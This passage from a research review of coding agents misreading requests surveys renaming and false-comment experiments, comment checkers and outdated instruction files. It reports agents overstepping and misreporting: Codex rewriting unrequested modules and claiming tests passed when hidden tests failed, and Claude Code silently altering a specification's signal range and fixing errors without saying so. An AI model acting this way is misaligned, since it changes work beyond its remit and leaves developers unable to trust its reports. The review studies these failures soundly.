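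A classifier that looks for user complaints will miss failures that users don't complain about. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines a failure as invisible when the output is wrong or off-target and the user doesn't react, or may even thank the AI. It also defines a mixed category, which includes cases where a user corrects a factual error but overlooks a requirement that the AI dropped. A harness that relies on pushback would detect the error but miss the dropped requirement.

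How often users leave problems unmentioned depends partly on their experience with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the users least practised with AI, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent ones. Pushing back is one of the habits of fluent users, so this gap is partly a matter of definition, but a detector based on pushback would still work worst for beginners. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced chatbot users often gave up on a failing conversation, and one hadn't known that giving feedback was possible. Anthropic's study of expertise found that when a Claude Code session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time without the agent having written any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

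Experienced developers can also miss misreadings if they don't read the code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers add features to an unfamiliar program with GitHub Copilot. One developer's solution passed 112 of 136 tests, but the developer had hardly opened the files and afterwards could explain nothing about the solution. That developer would have had little chance of spotting a misreading that the tests didn't cover. This is one case from a very small sample.

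Some failures don't appear in public logs. Entire.io saves a conversation when the developer commits code, so SWE-chat lacks sessions in which the developer threw everything away. Tang and colleagues can't see when a developer quietly rewrites the agent's work in the editor. They expect this to hide small coding errors more than broken rules, because people tend to complain about broken rules. The 27% is a share of complaints, and these gaps mean it can't be converted into a rate of misreading per request.

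A harness could detect some of the silent corrections by tracking changes to the code as well as the conversation. In the SWE-chat sessions that Baumann and colleagues could match to specific commits, people deleted about 30% of the code agents had produced. When the researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, they found that in 92 cases the deleted code had not reappeared in the commit in any form. Some of that code was probably temporary or faulty, and an agent can't tell which from the deletion alone. But it can tell that the developer didn't want something, and it could ask why.

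## Experiments that remove or falsify names and comments

Session logs show that an agent misread a request, but rarely why. Researchers can isolate a cause by renaming the identifiers in a program or inserting false comments, confirming that the program still behaves as before, and measuring how a model's answers change. In most of these experiments, the model explains code or predicts its output. This tests how the model reads a program, which is only part of how an agent interprets a request.

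### What models lose without names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the identifiers in existing programs with four kinds of substitute:

- neutral placeholders such as `class1` and `var2`
- long strings of near-identical characters
- words from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`
- names that suggest the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up

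In the first test, four models summarised what the code was for, and GPT-4o scored each summary out of 100 by comparing it with a reference. Some of the code came from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes (bundles of related data and functions) with descriptive names. After the renaming, the score for GPT-4o's own summaries of these classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. DeepSeek V3 was the least affected model, and its score fell from 87.7 to 76.7. When summarising a class that implements the game Minesweeper, GPT-4o recognised the game and explained how a player wins if the class had its original names, but with the new names it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game.

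Summaries of solutions to programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench hardly changed. Three models lost between 3 and 6 points and the fourth gained slightly. The names in these solutions are typically about two characters long, so they gave the models little information to begin with, and the steps of a standard algorithm reveal its purpose. A loop that makes a string read the same in both directions is recognisable whatever its variables are called. But the structure of code can't show that a number is an amount in cents, and everyday business code is full of facts like that.

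Le and colleagues then asked the models to predict what the more complex programs would output. Renaming doesn't change the output, so a model that follows the code step by step should do as well as before. Averaged over the four models, accuracy fell with every kind of substitute:

| Names in the code | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Neutral placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
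| Near-identical strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Words from another field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Misleading names did less harm than near-identical strings, perhaps because the strings are hard to tell apart, while a model that traces the code can see that a function named `compute_max` actually adds. Part of the drop may come from models recalling fewer memorized answers. Le and colleagues changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, and some models still gave the old outputs. Llama 4 Maverick did this for nine LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, five with near-identical strings and three with misleading names. Familiar names seem to prompt a model to recall an answer instead of working it out. A coding agent that does the same might build the usual version of a feature when the developer wants an unusual one, though this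 experiment didn't test that.

Names can also cause errors in code that nobody has tampered with. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether Java methods from real projects implemented particular algorithms, such as bubble sort or binary search. Only about 1,000 of the more than 70,000 methods did. When the researchers replaced all identifiers with random names, precision rose from 0.60 to 0.65 for GPT-4o mini, from 0.67 to 0.79 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.59 to 0.76 for Mixtral. Recall fell by 4 to 5 points for GPT-4o mini and Mixtral but rose by 4 for Llama, and F1 improved by 3 to 10 points. The researchers suggest that models can mistake a method called "sort" for bubble sort when it uses a different algorithm, and that a random name removes this false clue.

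The two studies are consistent. Bubble sort is a procedure that the code fully specifies, so a name can add little except a wrong hint. The purpose of a class, however, often isn't in the code. An agent deciding what a developer wants mostly needs to know about purpose, so poor names probably hurt it more than ignoring names would help.

Researchers noticed this double effect before coding agents became common. According to Le and colleagues, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that simple renaming made earlier code models perform much worse, and proposed a method for separating helpful from misleading signals in names.

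### False comments

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested false text more directly. The study took 1,279 questions about the behaviour of short Python programs, removed any comments, and then altered the programs in several ways without changing what they compute. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across 17 models when they had to predict the output without reasoning first.

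| Alteration | Average drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replace names with neutral placeholders | 4.56 |
| Rewrite conditions in a roundabout form | 1.63 |
| Insert code that never affects the result | 6.46 |
| All three of the above | 14.04 |
| Add comments that misdescribe the code | 13.47 |
| Add the same kind of false text as print statements | 13.28 |
| Add a plausible but false hint about the program's behaviour | 11.11 |

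False comments did about three times as much damage as missing names. The renaming figure is low partly because most of the programs already used the uninformative function name `f`. On the LiveCodeBench programs, which have meaningful function names, renaming lowered scores by 8.20 points and false comments lowered them by 15.96.

GPT-4o wrote the false comments to be generic and plainly wrong. The false hints were subtler, and they misled some models that had resisted the comments. On the LiveCodeBench programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell 7 points with false comments and 32 with false hints. Outdated comments in real projects may therefore mislead models more than these false comments did, because they were once true and are usually still plausible.

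Reasoning step by step before answering made the models more robust, but false comments or print statements still reduced their accuracy by up to 14%. Most alterations had little effect on models trained to reason at length, but these models produced two to three times as much text while resolving the contradictions. QwQ-32B could generate more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens (word fragments) in response to a false hint. All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

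A model that notices a false comment could warn the developer. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 15 models did so when asked to solve 600 short programming problems with false comments and hints of the same two kinds inserted. Without being told to check for errors, the models reported the false text in between 14% (o3-mini) and 59% (DeepSeek-R1) of cases. When they were told to check first, the range rose to 37–86%. GPT-4.1 went from 29% to 86%, so it could recognise most of the false text but usually didn't mention it unless told to check. These rates cover only flawed problems, so they don't show how often the same instruction makes a model complain about correct comments.

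Comments also affect the code that a model writes. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, gave four small models a programming puzzle together with comments in which a stronger model had outlined its solution. When the outline was correct, the small models' pass rate rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. When the researchers falsified a single step or the algorithm's name in these outlines, the gain disappeared. For Qwen3-8B, the pass rate was 53.6% with no outline, 70.8% with a correct one and 48.2% with a falsified one.

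Outlines for a different puzzle lowered the pass rate by 20.8 points, slightly more than the 17.9-point drop from random text of the same length. The small models had also been given the full description of the right puzzle, so these comments misled them even though the request was clear. An agent that opens a file with an old comment about a different design is in a similar position. A larger model would probably be misled less often, and a comment in an existing file may have less effect than one at the start of the model's own answer.

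### Wrong names that a newer model kept

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, studied Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the models in CodeCrash. The main test program draws a network whose nodes push each other apart. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed the force between the nodes from `repulsion` to `attraction`, and renamed `damping`, which slows the nodes down, to `amplification`.

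In readable code, the model corrected false names every time, apparently by checking the signs in the formulas and the structure of the data. False comments in readable code did not affect its analysis either. But each test ran only once.

The results changed when Guzmán Lorenzo first ran the program through an obfuscator, a tool that scrambles code and stores its names in an encoded table, and then asked the model to make it readable again. Wrong names survived in all 13 baseline runs on two programs. In 15 of 17 runs on the network program, the model's comments nevertheless described the operation correctly, so that a variable called `attraction` could sit beside a comment about the strength of the repulsion. (Guzmán Lorenzo scored these comments alone, knowing which names were wrong.)

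The wrong names survived in all 12 runs across four prompts, even though three of the prompts asked the model to verify the names. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead, `attraction` survived in one of five runs and `amplification` in none. The model could therefore produce the right names, and it kept the wrong ones because of how it interpreted the task. That may have been reasonable, since someone who wants scrambled code restored might want its original names, even if they were wrong.

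Li and colleagues found that telling models to check helped a lot, but their models only had to report the false text, while Opus had to replace it. An agent could likewise understand a function correctly and still pass on its misleading name to whoever reads the code next.

The same paper summarises an earlier study by Wang and colleagues (2024), in which misleading or shuffled names reduced the performance of early code models in the CodeBERT family more than random strings did. The models that Le and colleagues tested generally performed better with misleading names than with near-identical strings. The experiments used different tasks, but this contrast would be expected if newer models check names against the code more often.

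### Tools that check comments against code

When Opus wrote `attraction` beside a correct comment about repulsion, the conflict was visible in the text. Comment checkers look for such conflicts, usually between a function's documentation and its code. Early checkers searched for fixed patterns, as iComment (2007) did when it looked for words such as "must" and "should" in comments about locks and function calls. Language models can check almost any statement, but they raise far too many false alarms.

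In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2026) collected 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java projects. When they simply asked Llama 3.1 70B to find inconsistencies, it flagged at least 90% of the functions in every language. The main reason is that documentation is shorter than code. For example, documentation may not mention that the code moves to the start of a list before reading an item. Callers don't need to know this, but the model reports the omission as an inconsistency.

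DocPrism, their tool, separates these omissions from real errors. It works in three steps:

1. The model summarises the documentation and then the code.
2. The model fills in a form with three yes-or-no questions: whether the documentation describes something that the code doesn't do, whether the code contradicts the documentation, and whether the code does something that the documentation leaves out. After each question, the form has space for the conflicting text and an explanation.
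3. An ordinary program deletes the answers about omissions and displays the rest.

Xu and colleagues compared this with simpler designs on 52 Python functions that two of them had checked by hand. When the prompt defined the three categories and told the model not to report omissions, the model still flagged 98% of the functions. When the model instead labelled each finding with its category and a program deleted the omissions, the rate fell to 48%. Some omissions got through because the model had labelled them as contradictions. The rate was 14% with a separate question for each category, as in DocPrism.

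F1 rose from 0.22 with the plainest prompt, which flagged 94% of the functions, to 0.77 with DocPrism. Both scores are based on very few inconsistent functions. The published rates imply that six of the 52 functions were inconsistent, that the plain prompt flagged 49, including all six, and that DocPrism flagged seven, five of them correctly. DocPrism's recall would then be five out of six, or 0.83. The paper's table gives 0.71, which doesn't match the F1 of 0.77.

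The larger collection gives a better idea of everyday performance. DocPrism flagged 17% of the 1,991 functions, and 63% of those flags were correct. Nearly half of the false findings came from faulty reasoning about the code or the documentation. A further third arose because the model had no information about what another function did. Xu and colleagues didn't check the functions that DocPrism passed, so its recall here is unknown. But the 211 confirmed cases mean at least 11% of documented functions in these well-maintained projects have an error in the code or the documentation. Newer models may flag less by default, although GPT-4.1 still flagged 82–91% of the functions when told to ignore omissions.

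DocPrism examines a single version of the code. Other checkers run after someone edits a function and check whether the existing comment still fits. *CCISolver* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network that takes the old comment, the new code and the changes to the code. If it detects a conflict, a larger model rewrites the comment. The detector reached an F1 of 89.54%, and people judged about 65% of the rewritten comments successful.

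Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, use the edit in more detail by marking each piece of code as added, deleted, replaced or kept. They give the model the old and new pieces separately, so that it can connect a deleted word in the code with the same word in the comment. On the dataset that Zhong and colleagues built, this method raised F1 to 93.38%. Its model has only 220 million parameters, but it beat versions of much larger models that the researchers had trained for the same task.

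These scores aren't comparable with DocPrism's 0.77. They were measured on data from project histories, and the people who compiled the data assumed that if a developer changed a comment along with the code, the old comment was wrong for the new code. Zhong and colleagues checked 600 such cases by hand and found that in 45.67% the old comment was still correct. Usually the developer had only added or removed some detail. They built a cleaner dataset by having three language models vote on each case, but it still pairs old comments with new code in combinations that never existed in a project.

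Xu and colleagues tested an earlier checker, C4RLLaMA, on data of this kind and found a precision of 0.83. But it flagged all 500 Java functions in their own collection, and its precision in a sample was 0.08. They didn't test CCISolver or the method by Nguyen and colleagues, which have the advantage of using the edit as input.

### A function that contradicts its comment

The following Python function has a name that suggests descending order, a comment that promises the newest orders first, and a body that sorts in ascending order:

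```python
def sort_descending(orders):
    """Return the orders, newest first."""
    return sorted(orders, key=lambda order: order.date)
```

Python's `sorted` puts the lowest value first unless the programmer adds `reverse=True`. Orders from 1, 5 and 9 March therefore come back oldest first.

A checker like DocPrism could flag "newest first" as contradicting the last line. The name is ambiguous because "descending" could refer to the date, which agrees with the comment, or to the age of the order, which puts the oldest order first and agrees with the code.

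At least two histories could have produced this text. The programmer may have wanted the newest orders first and forgotten `reverse=True`, in which case the comment reflects the intent and the code has a bug. Or the function may once have returned the newest orders first, until a later developer who needed a chronological report removed `reverse=True` without updating the name or the comment. In that case, the code reflects the intent. The file is the same either way, so a checker that reads only the file cannot tell which happened. Xu and colleagues make this point about a real function whose documentation says it returns the highest index plus one, while the code returns the highest index. DocPrism therefore explains conflicts and leaves corrections to the developer.

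Counting how many cues support each reading doesn't solve the problem. The name and the comment may both suggest newest-first order, but the same person probably wrote them at the same time, so they are hardly independent evidence.

Edit history helps somewhat. In the second case, a checker that examines edits would detect the removal of `reverse=True` and could flag the comment immediately, but the edit would look the same if a developer had deleted it by accident. In the first case, the code was wrong from the beginning. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a comment was correct before the edit, but here the comment would have matched the intent and not the code. CCISolver repairs conflicts by changing the comment, so it might write "oldest first" for this function and document the bug as intended behaviour.

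Other parts of the project may provide better evidence. If a web page displays the first order from the list under the heading "Latest order", the page needs the newest order first. An agent could also run the function on three sample orders and check the output. That would show what the code does now, but the developer may want something else.

Suppose the developer asks the agent to show each customer's latest order. An agent that trusts the name or comment of `sort_descending` will take the function's first result and display the oldest order. It has understood the request but relied on false information in the project. An agent that has noticed the conflict can ask, "`sort_descending` returns the oldest order first, but its comment reads 'newest first'. Should I fix the function?" The developer can answer in seconds. Outdated instruction files create the same problem across a whole project.

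### Using conflicts to predict misreadings

None of these researchers tested whether conflicts among names, comments and code predict that an agent will misread a request. A direct test would give agents tasks in projects with known conflicts and measure whether they misread requests more often near those conflicts. The existing experiments show only that false text lowers accuracy and that real projects contain a good deal of it, which makes a connection plausible.

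Even if the connection is strong, a checker would raise many irrelevant flags. At DocPrism's rates, an agent that reads 20 documented functions for a task would get between three and four flags. About two would be correct, and most would probably have nothing to do with the request. The check would also take more than seven minutes at the 22 seconds per function that Xu and colleagues report, though newer hardware and models could shorten that. Checking only the functions that the agent plans to edit or call would remove much of the irrelevant flagging.

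A checker could also compare the agent's changes with the comments that were there before. If a developer asks for orders "sorted by date" and the agent changes a working function, documented as newest first, to sort oldest first, the old comment contradicts the new code. Many requests are meant to change what the code does, so the checker can't tell whether the agent misread this one. But it can show the agent which documented behaviour it is about to change, so that the agent can ask the developer about it. The checker needs the old comment for this, because an agent that misreads the request will often update the comment to match its new code, which removes the conflict from the file.

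## Experiments with missing, wrong and outdated documentation

A false comment usually misleads an agent about one function, but a wrong line in an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md can affect every task because the harness loads the file at the start of each session.

### Missing documents and wrong ones

In an early comparison, Macke and Doyle (2024) found that incorrect documentation can harm a language model's understanding of code, while missing or incomplete documentation doesn't necessarily do so, as de Macedo and da Costa report in *Reversa* (2026). A survey, *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025), describes a study with the same result and interprets it as a sign that models rely more on code than on documentation. That would explain why models can do without documentation, but not why incorrect documentation harms their understanding. More likely,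 a model can usually work out what code does from the code itself, but still gives weight to any accompanying documentation.

Existing documentation often leaves out a lot. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) defines a description as equivalent to its code if a model can rebuild the code from the description and the rest of the file. When GPT-4.1 nano tried to rebuild a real function from its docstring, "Soft breaks", the code it wrote called the wrong function and skipped a setting that other parts of the program use.

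Their tool has a model write code from the docstring, compare it with the real code and add missing details to the docstring, for up to five rounds. Tests confirmed that the generated code was equivalent to the real code for 53.4% of 238 functions, against 34.0% when the model wrote the docstring in one step. The researchers then hid the code and asked the model to predict values that the projects' tests expect. It got 58.3% right with the original docstrings, 70.2% with the one-step docstrings and 74.2% with the tool's docstrings.

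This kind of documentation comes from the code, so it describes any bugs as accurately as correct behavior and can't show what the developer wanted.

A missing document does more harm when it held the only copy of a fact. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built projects in which each of eight parts needed a value from its own file. When they withheld some values, the agents typically failed exactly the tests that depended on those values. With all eight files deleted, Claude Opus reported in all eight trials that it couldn't continue. Claude Sonnet did so in two of eight trials and Claude Haiku in one, while GPT-5 in Codex never did. Haiku created a missing file itself in three trials.

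The same researchers compared correct, missing and outdated documents. In their test project, a written standard and the existing code could disagree on ten conventions, such as whether to store money as whole cents or as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. They ran ten trials for each condition.

| What the agent had | Choices that used the better convention |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
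| No standard, only code with the better convention | 33% |
| A standard with the worse convention, and code with the better one | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than keeping it. But having no standard also caused problems, because agents with just the code to guide them followed its convention only a third of the time. Macke and Doyle's finding about missing documentation concerns understanding existing code. An agent writing new code also has to choose among conventions that would all work, and it may not use the existing code as a guide.

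### How instruction files go out of date

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched 356 public repositories for instruction files that refer to code that no longer exists. They used a checker built for README files. The checker extracts anything that looks like a code name or file path and flags those that were in the project at the instruction file's first commit but have since disappeared.

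The checker flagged 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%), but these came from 23.0% of the repositories (82). One author inspected 50 of the flags and judged 64% genuine, 24% false alarms and 12% unclear. If that holds for the rest, roughly 15% or more of the repositories have at least one dead reference of this kind. The method misses references that developers added in later edits. It also can't detect an outdated statement that names no code, such as "amounts are in dollars" in a project that has switched to cents.

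Even active projects have outdated documentation. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that after Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file of instructions for agents still listed version 18 for another 13 days. The paper also cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit.

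### Forty projects with a contradictory instruction file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to see what agents do with such files. In each, the existing code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used Python's logging system. The agent had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices, and the request described only the feature's behaviour.

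There were 16 kinds of choices, and each kind appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project twice under two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence giving the existing code precedence.

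| | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs whose final reply named the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

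Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the instruction file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code followed the file less than half the time for two kinds of choice, money and configuration. This may be because a mismatch in either can break a program, while mixing `print` and logging only makes the code untidy.

Claude Code noticed the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code almost every time. In one reply, it listed four modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", so it had compared the two and concluded that the code was wrong. In the 79 runs whose replies mentioned the conflict, 86.2% of its choices still followed CLAUDE.md. A benchmark that scored only whether the agent mentions a conflict would give Claude Code 99%, although its code was hardly better than that of an agent that had noticed nothing.

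An agent can also notice a difference and not mention it. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing modules to match the instruction file, so it almost certainly noticed that they differed, but only two of its replies mentioned the conflict. The rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, so a developer who had asked for one small feature would have found much of the project changed. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, Codex replaced a set of named constants with plain strings, and the old tests could no longer import the names.

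Whether these choices count as misreadings depends on what the developer wanted. Xu and Wu assume that the code reflects the current intent, but the projects are artificial and the agents had no way to know this. A team that has just decided to adopt `print` and hasn't yet converted its old modules would have exactly the same files. Claude Code's interpretation was reasonable on the evidence it had. The weak point is that it raised the conflict only after writing the code. (The runs were unattended, so nobody could have answered a question.)

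### Why the instruction file wins

Xu and Wu attribute the result to the model receiving the instruction file in a user message and the code as tool output. Claude Code also prefaces the file with the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Developers train language models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that a hidden command in a web page can't take over the agent. The same training gives an outdated line in CLAUDE.md priority over the code it once described.

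Agents can follow the file without the forceful preamble. Codex has no such text and followed the file in 93.9% of choices, compared with 86.4% for Claude Code.

The effect of the extra sentence fits this account, because that sentence makes following the code an instruction too. But a direct order to follow the code would probably change an agent's behaviour whatever the original cause. Wording may also matter, since "Use `print`" is a command and a module full of logging calls contains none. A better test would put the same outdated line in an ordinary file that the agent has to open, so that the line and the code both arrive as tool output.

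An experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues comes close to this. Their standard was in a file called STYLE.md, which Claude Code and Codex don't normally load automatically. In 39 trials where the standard conflicted with the code, agents followed the standard on every contested choice, even when it required the worse practice. The standard presumably arrived as tool output, which would count against Xu and Wu's explanation, but at least some of the tasks told agents to reread it, which would have given it the backing of an instruction. Mohammadi and colleagues don't determine why agents followed the standard, and the two studies together don't settle it.

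### The precedence sentence and its limit

The extra sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. It raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The rewrites stopped, and all 160 runs passed their tests. The sentence takes almost no effort to add and works without anyone first finding the outdated line. Xu and Wu didn't test the two instructions separately, so the request to list inconsistencies may account for some of the effect.

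The precedence sentence doesn't help an agent determine which source is right. Xu and Wu limit their study to projects whose instruction file is outdated, but an agent can't tell whether it is in such a project. In some of the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues, the standard required whole cents and the existing code used floating-point numbers. An agent that followed the standard wrote the better program. With the precedence sentence, it would probably have used floating-point numbers like the existing code and mentioned the discrepancy at the end.

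By a rough calculation, the sentence is worth adding if the code reflects the developer's intent in more than about 50% of conflicts. This assumes agents behave as they did in Xu and Wu's experiment. If the code is right in 90% of conflicts, agents would make the right choice about 13% of the time without the sentence and at least 82% of the time with it. If the code is right in only 20% of conflicts, the figures are 73% without the sentence and at most 25% with it.

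Nobody has measured how often the code is right in real conflicts with documentation. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from pull requests (proposed changes) written by coding agents. Among those that changed code and documentation in different commits, the code came first in 82.5%. If documentation usually lags behind, trusting the code is a sensible default. It is a poor default for a team that writes down a new rule first and converts its old code gradually, and wrong for any rule that exists because the old code is faulty.

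Xu and Wu suggest that models should learn to tell descriptions from rules. An agent can check "We use `print` for progress messages" against the code, but "Run the tests before you commit" is an order that the code can't contradict. The distinction helps, but many lines can be read either way. "Store amounts in cents" could describe what the code does or state what the team wants it to do. In such cases the agent needs to ask, preferably before it writes anything. HiL-Bench, covered later, uses planted contradictions to test whether agents ask.

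### When a standing rule clashes with the request

An instruction file can cause a misreading even if it is up to date. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents the same 278-word file of rules for small web services. One rule was to add idempotency keys, which are labels that stop a repeated request, such as a payment, from taking effect twice. Another was to do exactly what the task asks. The tasks didn't ask for these keys, so the two rules conflicted, which Dhuri hadn't planned.

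Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode prioritized the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex added the keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. In those steps, its code passed the tests Codex had written itself but failed more than half of the hidden tests.

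The hidden tests reflect Dhuri's view of which rule should take precedence. A payments team might well have preferred the keys. The 11 steps also come from only four projects, where later steps built on earlier ones, so Codex may have made the same decision only a few times.

### Outdated commands and paths

In principle, an outdated path produces an error message, unlike an outdated convention. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues took three outdated lines from real projects for *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026): a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. They ran two Claude models on 22 bug-fixing tasks, with the outdated line left unchanged, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how often an agent used the old path.

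| Line in the instruction file | Left outdated | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run in all three conditions, so a benchmark that counts only successful fixes would show no difference. The outdated line mattered when the task led the agent to it. Every fix in the first project ended with a test run, but no task in the third project required the file that had moved. Claude Sonnet sometimes followed the instruction file even when it had better information. In 12 of 20 runs, it searched the old folder although the bug report named the correct module.

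The outdated test command also failed without Claude Code recording an error. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had piped the output through a command such as `tail`, which prints only the last few lines, and the shell reported that `tail` had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of its fix ran no tests. The printed output did show this, and the agents generally recovered within a few steps. Sonnet averaged 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one.

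The agent's final report mentioned the mismatch in only 21 of the 133 runs in which it used an old path. Whether a mismatch gets reported seems to depend on when the agent finds it. In one set of 20 runs, Sonnet usually found that the test folder was missing while checking its fix, and it mentioned this in 17 of them. In another 20, it found this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it. No agent corrected the instruction file or suggested correcting it. Leaving the file alone was defensible because the task was to fix a bug, but the next session would start with the same wrong line.

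These results qualify the advice to delete outdated documents. Sonnet needed as many tool calls without the test command as with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. Without the procedure, both models sometimes guessed the old folder from the structure of the code. Correcting the line was the only remedy that worked every time. Correcting paths is also easy to automate, since a harness can check whether a path exists without judging intent.

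### Whether instruction files help at all

Correct instruction files have little effect on whether agents complete their tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai, tested four agents on 300 tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark and 138 new tasks from lesser-known projects. The agents worked with no instruction file, with a model-generated one or, on the new tasks, with the one the project's developers had written.

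Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three differences could be due to chance. Cost rose by 20–23% with generated files and by up to 19% with developers' files. The instructions did affect the agents' behavior. Agents used `uv`, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files.

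Generated instruction files mostly repeat information found elsewhere in the project. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, these files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the files developers had written. An instruction file can therefore make up for missing documentation, but it adds little when the existing documentation is good.

The benchmark is of little use for studying misreadings because its requests were unusually clear. Many of the original GitHub issues were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them as detailed descriptions. When the researchers rewrote SWE-bench issues in the same way to check this step, GPT-5.2's success rate without an instruction file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and a smaller Qwen model's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. A clearer request made far more difference than an instruction file did. However, the model that rewrote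 the requests had seen the correct solution and could add details that an agent might not find anywhere in the project.

In real sessions, agents seldom turn to conventional documentation. Gao and Chen extracted 3,033 interactions with documentation files from 557 SWE-chat sessions. Descriptions of how to call a piece of software, the subject of much research on documentation, made up 1.3%. Instruction files made up 35.4%, and plans and notes that agents had written for themselves made up 25.1%. A misreading that an agent writes into its plan could therefore carry over into later work, although Gao and Chen didn't look for this.

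They found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against a document, or read a document and then asked the user about it. Agents also tested less often than usual just after consulting documentation. But their method records only actions, so it would miss an agent comparing two texts in its reasoning. Claude Code's replies in Xu and Wu's experiment suggest that agents notice more conflicts than their actions show.

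### Correcting a specification without telling the user

The task specification itself may also be faulty. Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, gave Claude Code and Codex nearly identical written instructions for a physics program. The program had to add 100 simulated signals to noise from a planned detector, the Einstein Telescope, and count how many it could recover.

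The instructions didn't match the computer's software and files in three places. They included a command option that the installed software lacked, numbered the data files from 1 to 100 when the real ones ran from 0 to 99, and led to a noise file whose header the next step couldn't read. Claude Code fixed all three problems without reporting them and finished in 3.4 minutes. Codex reported each problem, repaired it and restarted the affected stage, and took 15.9 minutes in all. Both recovered all 100 signals.

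Silent correction did not harm these results because each mismatch had an obvious solution, but it left the errors in the instructions for the next person who used them.

In a second run, Inguglia asked for signals with strengths between 7 and 50. The program counts a signal as detected only if its strength is above 8, so a few of the weakest should go undetected. Codex used the range as written and recovered 99 signals. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8 without reporting it and recovered all 100. Inguglia calls the instruction ambiguous because it didn't mention the threshold, but the range itself was clear. Claude Code's change meant that the experiment no longer answered the original question, and the perfect score didn't reveal this.

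Xu and Wu's experiment found the reverse pattern, with Claude Code reporting nearly every conflict and Codex almost none. Inguglia ran each agent only once per version of the task, and the two studies used different kinds of tasks and probably different models. Whether an agent reports one kind of conflict is thus a poor predictor of whether it will report another.

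## Experiments that delete details from short programming problems

When a specification is missing a detail, an agent has no statement to compare with the code, as it would with an outdated document. To test whether models notice such gaps, researchers delete details from a complete programming problem and see whether the model asks for them before writing code. Because the researchers know what they deleted, they know which questions the model should have asked.

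### How ClarifyCodeBench works

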